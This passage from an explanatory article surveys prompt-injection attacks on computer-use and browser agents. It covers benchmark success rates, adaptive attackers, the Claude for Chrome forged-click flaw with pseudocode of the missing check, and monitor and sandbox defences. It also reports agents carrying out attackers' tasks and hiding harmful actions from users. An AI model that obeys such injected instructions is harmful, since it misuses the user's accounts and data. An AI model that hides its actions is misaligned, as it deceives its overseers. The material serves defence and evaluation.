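| VPI-Bench | 306 cases on five platforms, with the hostile instruction visible on the page | On some platforms, attacks deceived computer-use agents in up to 51% of cases and browser agents in up to 100% |
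| RedTeamCUA | 864 cases on a virtual desktop connected to copies of web services | Agents attempted the attacker's task in up to 92.5% of cases; attacks succeeded in 42.9% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 7.6% with Operator |

These results depend heavily on what the testers counted. In WASP, an agent that opened the settings page as the attacker wanted and then got lost was counted as having started the attacker's task but not finished it. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". The phrase is useful because the same agents often got lost in their users' tasks too.

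An attack's success rate is the product of two other rates:

```
attack success = share of attacks the agent attempts
                 × share of those attempts it completes
```

In a hypothetical example, an agent that attempts 80% of attacks and completes 20% of those attempts has an attack success rate of 16%. If its successor is just as easy to deceive but completes 90% of its attempts, the rate rises to 72%. Developers don't want to make the agent less capable, so to bring the rate below 1% they have to reduce the share of attacks it attempts to about 1%.

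RedTeamCUA shows this happening. Its developers later tested the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 in complete runs, where the agent had to find its own way to the hostile content, and attacks succeeded in 60% of cases. The two figures for Claude aren't strictly comparable because many of the earlier runs started with the agent already at the injection, though that should have made the attack easier.

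Agents have since become much better at using computers. In 2024 the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the test's successor, OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Attacks are therefore less likely to fail because the agent can't operate the interface.

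Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models harder to deceive, and training against injections probably matters more. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a benchmark in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0% of cases and against GPT-5.5 in 20.8%. In tests with attackers who adapted to the model, Anthropic's small budget model, Haiku 5.5, resisted injections in coding and computer use about as well as the company's largest models, according to *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026).

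### What developers report

The benchmark that Schneier quotes comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan reports that in one three-week contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%, though the total includes people's early experiments. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user.

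Gray Swan builds a fixed benchmark from attacks that work on several models. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical computer use. The scenarios involve serious harm, such as stolen data or unintended payments. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

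| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic ran its models without their special protections against prompt injection, but kept the filters that pass some dangerous requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Other developers' models may have had extra protections.

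Most of the attacks that still worked against Fable 5.1 used the screen. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on this benchmark was also mostly in graphical computer use. One plausible reason is that a harness can wrap an email in tags that mark it as outside data, but a screenshot may show the user's own document, a menu and a stranger's message with no labels to separate them. The scenarios also differ between the three settings, so some of the gap may come from harder tests.

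Anthropic reports five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, about 0.07%. With so few successes, the true rate on similar attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%.

The tests also change. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts on this benchmark, according to Schneier, but in September its rate was 4.8%. Opus 5 hadn't become easier to deceive, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. A published rate describes a model against one collection of attacks, and attackers keep inventing more.

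Anthropic acknowledges this and warns that fixed collections "can provide a false sense of security", so it also tests its models against attackers who revise their attacks after each failure. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a graphical interface, such attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards switched on. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

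Safeguards outside the model have sometimes helped more than a better model. When Anthropic released its browser extension more widely, it tested four models against an attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows Anthropic's figures for the share of individual attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With the old safeguards | With the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
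| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without safeguards, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 cut the rate by less than half. The new safeguards cut it by 80% for Haiku and by more for every other model.

By July 2026, none of the attacks in Anthropic's browser test worked on Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. This result is too weak to support the article's headline, which suggests that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of around 2%. The attacks may also have been out of date. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic used browser attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7, and it notes that these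 still succeed against more recent models without additional safeguards.

Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four companies, the latest dated May 28, 2026. Anthropic gave injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through connectors (links to outside services). Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6, which resisted injections typed into the chat better than those arriving through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison doesn't show how often attacks still work.

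### Why a low rate per attempt is not enough

Low rates add up over repeated attempts, as with the hostile emails sent to the invoice assistant. The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives these chances of at least one success:

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 63% |

If a model becomes ten times better at resisting attacks, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to succeed. This helps, but the attacker can send ten times as many emails at almost no extra cost.

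Repeated attempts against Opus 4.6 were far from independent. At a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts that an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts, yet in about a fifth of the test cases the attacker still had not succeeded after 200. Presumably some tasks gave the attacker little to work with. The formula therefore overstates the risk to one agent doing one task.

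Independence between attempts matters much less when an attack reaches many agents. If an email hijacks 0.1% of the agents that read it and a million agents read it, the expected number of hijacked agents is 1,000, whether or not the successes are independent. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is fair for a patient attack on one company but weaker for mass email. Anthropic itself notes that an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

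Benchmark averages can also understate the danger, because an attacker can buy access to the same model, try a hundred messages in private and send only the most effective one.

### Claude for Chrome: a forged click

In July 2026, Manifold Security published an attack on Claude for Chrome that did not require deceiving the model. The extension comes with nine ready-made tasks that a user can start with a click on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. One finds promotional messages in the user's Gmail inbox and clicks their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar.

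The extension waited for a click before it started a task, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click. A second extension in the same browser could therefore forge one with a few lines of code, as Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains. Claude then received a genuine Anthropic task and carried it out with the user's accounts. In outline:

```
when a click on a task arrives:
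    check that a real user made it       # missing
    check that the task is on the list   # present
    start the task in the user's browser
```

Claude read no hostile text at the start of the attack, so resistance to prompt injection made no difference. Manifold reproduced the flaw with Opus, Sonnet and Fable selected. As with the CoreBreak flaws, the harness accepted a request without verifying who made it.

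The forged tasks could reach Gmail, the user's latest Google Doc with its comments, and Google Calendar, according to The Hacker News (2026). OffSeq, a site that tracks security threats, also lists Salesforce, a customer database. The rogue extension didn't need permission to open any of these itself because Claude, acting as a confused deputy, opened them on its behalf.

According to The Hacker News, an extension must be able to run a script on claude.ai to carry out the attack, though Constantin writes that "any browser extension you install" can do so. The extension could only choose from the nine tasks, not write new instructions for Claude. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task in a dialog box. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity in that mode, and as critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking", which let the task run silently.

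The approval box offers less protection than it seems. The user would see a familiar task from Anthropic, perhaps while already using Claude, and might well approve it. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* describes the victim as seeing only a normal-looking interaction or a brief permission prompt. Users would notice the attack only if they remembered that they hadn't requested the task.

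An earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, let other extensions send Claude any prompt they liked. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside callers to the fixed list of tasks. This reduced the action space, which is why the July attack couldn't simply order Claude to forward the inbox. Malwarebytes notes that the restriction "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it".

Manifold reported the forged clicks in May too. The relevant code was the same in version 1.0.80, eight releases later, and OffSeq records the flaw as still present on July 7. Malwarebytes writes that Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's two reports the next day and later closed both as resolved, while OffSeq writes that Anthropic is tracking the flaw as part of a broader issue. Both could be true if Anthropic closed the click report as a duplicate of work already under way. The second report concerned a parameter that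 could bypass permissions. According to TechRadar, Anthropic classified it as informational because only its own systems ever set that parameter, and OffSeq agrees that nobody could exploit the parameter on its own.

The forged click looks simple to fix, because browsers mark whether a click event came from a user or a script, and the extension could check that mark. It would be safer still to let tasks that read private data start only from the extension's own panel, where other extensions can't normally run scripts.

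### Limits that don't depend on understanding the click

Rules about clicks do little to restrict a computer-use agent, so most practical limits apply to its environment: which sites it can open, which accounts are logged in, and which machine it runs on.

**Site and application lists.** OpenAI lets administrators restrict GPT-6 Astra to approved websites and desktop programs and limit uploads and downloads, according to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*. Enterprise access was off by default at launch. A site list keeps the agent away from pages built for an attack and makes it harder to send data to an attacker's server. It doesn't keep out hostile text, because many approved sites carry text written by strangers. In WASP, the injections were in posts on sites the user had asked the agent to use. Data can also leave through an approved site, as when Claude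 Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account at an approved address. For the invoice assistant, a list with the bank and 200 supplier portals is a good start, but the assistant also needs the email site, which is the most likely source of an attack.

**Separate accounts.** A fresh browser profile with no logins removes most of what a hijacked agent could steal or misuse. It is probably the easiest protection in this section to set up, and tasks like comparing prices work just as well without logins. Tasks that need an account are harder to protect. The company could give the invoice assistant its own login at the bank, with permission to prepare payments but not to release them. Because the bank enforces this limit, it holds whatever the agent clicks, unlike any rule in the harness. This only works if the service offers restricted accounts, and many small websites don't.

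**Confirmation before important actions.** Operator asked its user to confirm critical actions, and OpenAI also monitored the agent's behaviour. Confirmation is easy to enforce with a typed tool, because the harness can pause every call to *pay* and show its exact arguments. When the agent acts through a screen, the click that makes the payment first has to be identified. A hijacked model may not ask for confirmation if the decision is left to it, while separate code or a second model would have to interpret a page that may be misleading.

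A second model can still catch a lot of unintended behaviour. OpenAI tested its computer-use agents for this, which is a separate problem from prompt injection. According to the developer site Tenten, a reviewing model lowered the rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The mistakes a better agent makes may be ones that a reviewing model also tends to miss.

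The confirmation box should show the user the actual page or transaction, not the agent's summary. Even then, approval fatigue remains a problem. Requiring confirmation only for payments, messages to new people and deletions would interrupt the user less often, but it would miss harm that builds up through ordinary steps.

**Isolated virtual machines.** Running the agent in a virtual machine protects the files and programs on the user's own computer. It also normally keeps a hostile page away from services on that computer, such as AutoGen Studio. But if the user logs in to a bank inside the virtual machine, a hijacked agent can empty the account. Isolation helps most when the machine starts out empty, receives only the files the task needs and is deleted afterwards.

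**Checking requests behind the screen.** A click on a website usually has to send a request before it changes anything on the server, and the request is much easier to interpret than the click. ceLLMate, a research system from 2025, takes advantage of this by using a map of each site that connects the browser's low-level behaviour with meaningful actions, such as sending a message or placing an order, and applying the policy to those actions. For the invoice assistant, such a policy could block every request that adds a payee, whichever button triggered it. However, someone has to make the map and update it whenever the site changes, and the method doesn't cover desktop programs that keep their data locally.

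An agent should use typed tools where they exist. If the bank offers an API, the assistant shouldn't click through its website. Unlike a click on a screen, a call to a tool that takes an invoice number shows the harness which action it is about to perform, and lets it compare the arguments with a policy and record exactly what happened. The gap between 0.0% and 4.1% in Fable 5.1's results also favours tools, though the scenarios differ. An agent could use the screen only to read a supplier's portal and make the payment through a tool, but the account and amount should still come from the company's records.

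### Plans for a screen that nobody has seen yet

CaMeL protects an agent by having a model write the plan before any model reads outside data. This seems impossible for a computer-use agent, which normally looks at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) proposes a way round this, based on the observation that programs are fairly predictable even if their exact appearance isn't. A planning model that has never seen the screen can still write down what to do in each likely situation:

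```
open the supplier's portal
if a login page appears:         log in with the saved account
if a list of invoices appears:   download the newest one
if anything else appears:        stop and ask the user
```

A second model checks the screen for details the plan depends on, such as whether a login page is showing or where the download button is, but it can't add steps to the plan. An instruction on the portal to open the user's email has no effect, because no branch of the plan opens the email.

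The plan still depends on what the second model sees. A hostile page can imitate a login page or disguise one button as another to push the agent into a branch that the plan permits but the situation doesn't call for. The paper calls this branch steering and concludes that it needs further defences. The attack is similar to the false account number in CaMeL, but probably worse, because a false position for the download button could make the agent press something else, while false data passed to a typed tool can change only the arguments of a known action.

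Visual tricks of this kind can be simple. In tests by Zhang, Yu and Yang in 2024, agents clicked on fake pop-up windows in 86% of cases on average. Newer models probably do better, but the attack looks like part of the program and gives the model no suspicious instruction to refuse.

On OSWorld, leading models kept at most 57% of their performance under this design, so an agent that would otherwise complete 70 of 100 tasks would complete at most about 40. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a strong planner compensated for their weak planning. CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. This design did far better on OSWorld, probably because desktop work is more predictable.

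### Programs with no other interface

The main argument for accepting these risks is that much software was built for people to use. An old accounting program, a government form or a small supplier's portal may have no interface for other programs. As Collab365 points out, a capable model can use such applications anyway. For a company that relies on them, the alternative to a computer-use agent is often an employee who copies numbers from one window to another. Employees also make mistakes and fall for fraudulent emails, so it is fairer to compare an agent's error rate with theirs than with zero.

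This argument is quite strong for tasks that are read-only or easy to undo. If a hijacked agent downloads the wrong invoice from a portal, with no other accounts open and no way to send anything out, the company loses a few minutes. The argument is much weaker for payments, because a thousand copies of one agent share the same weakness, whereas a trained clerk who receives a thousand fraudulent emails becomes suspicious and warns the others.

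The company could therefore let the assistant use the screen for everything up to the payment. The assistant would log in to the portals that have no other interface, collect the invoices and enter the payments on the bank's website as drafts, using a login that can't release them. An employee would then compare the week's drafts with the purchase orders and release the payments. This takes perhaps half an hour a week and works equally well whether the agent's injection rate is 1% or 0.1%.
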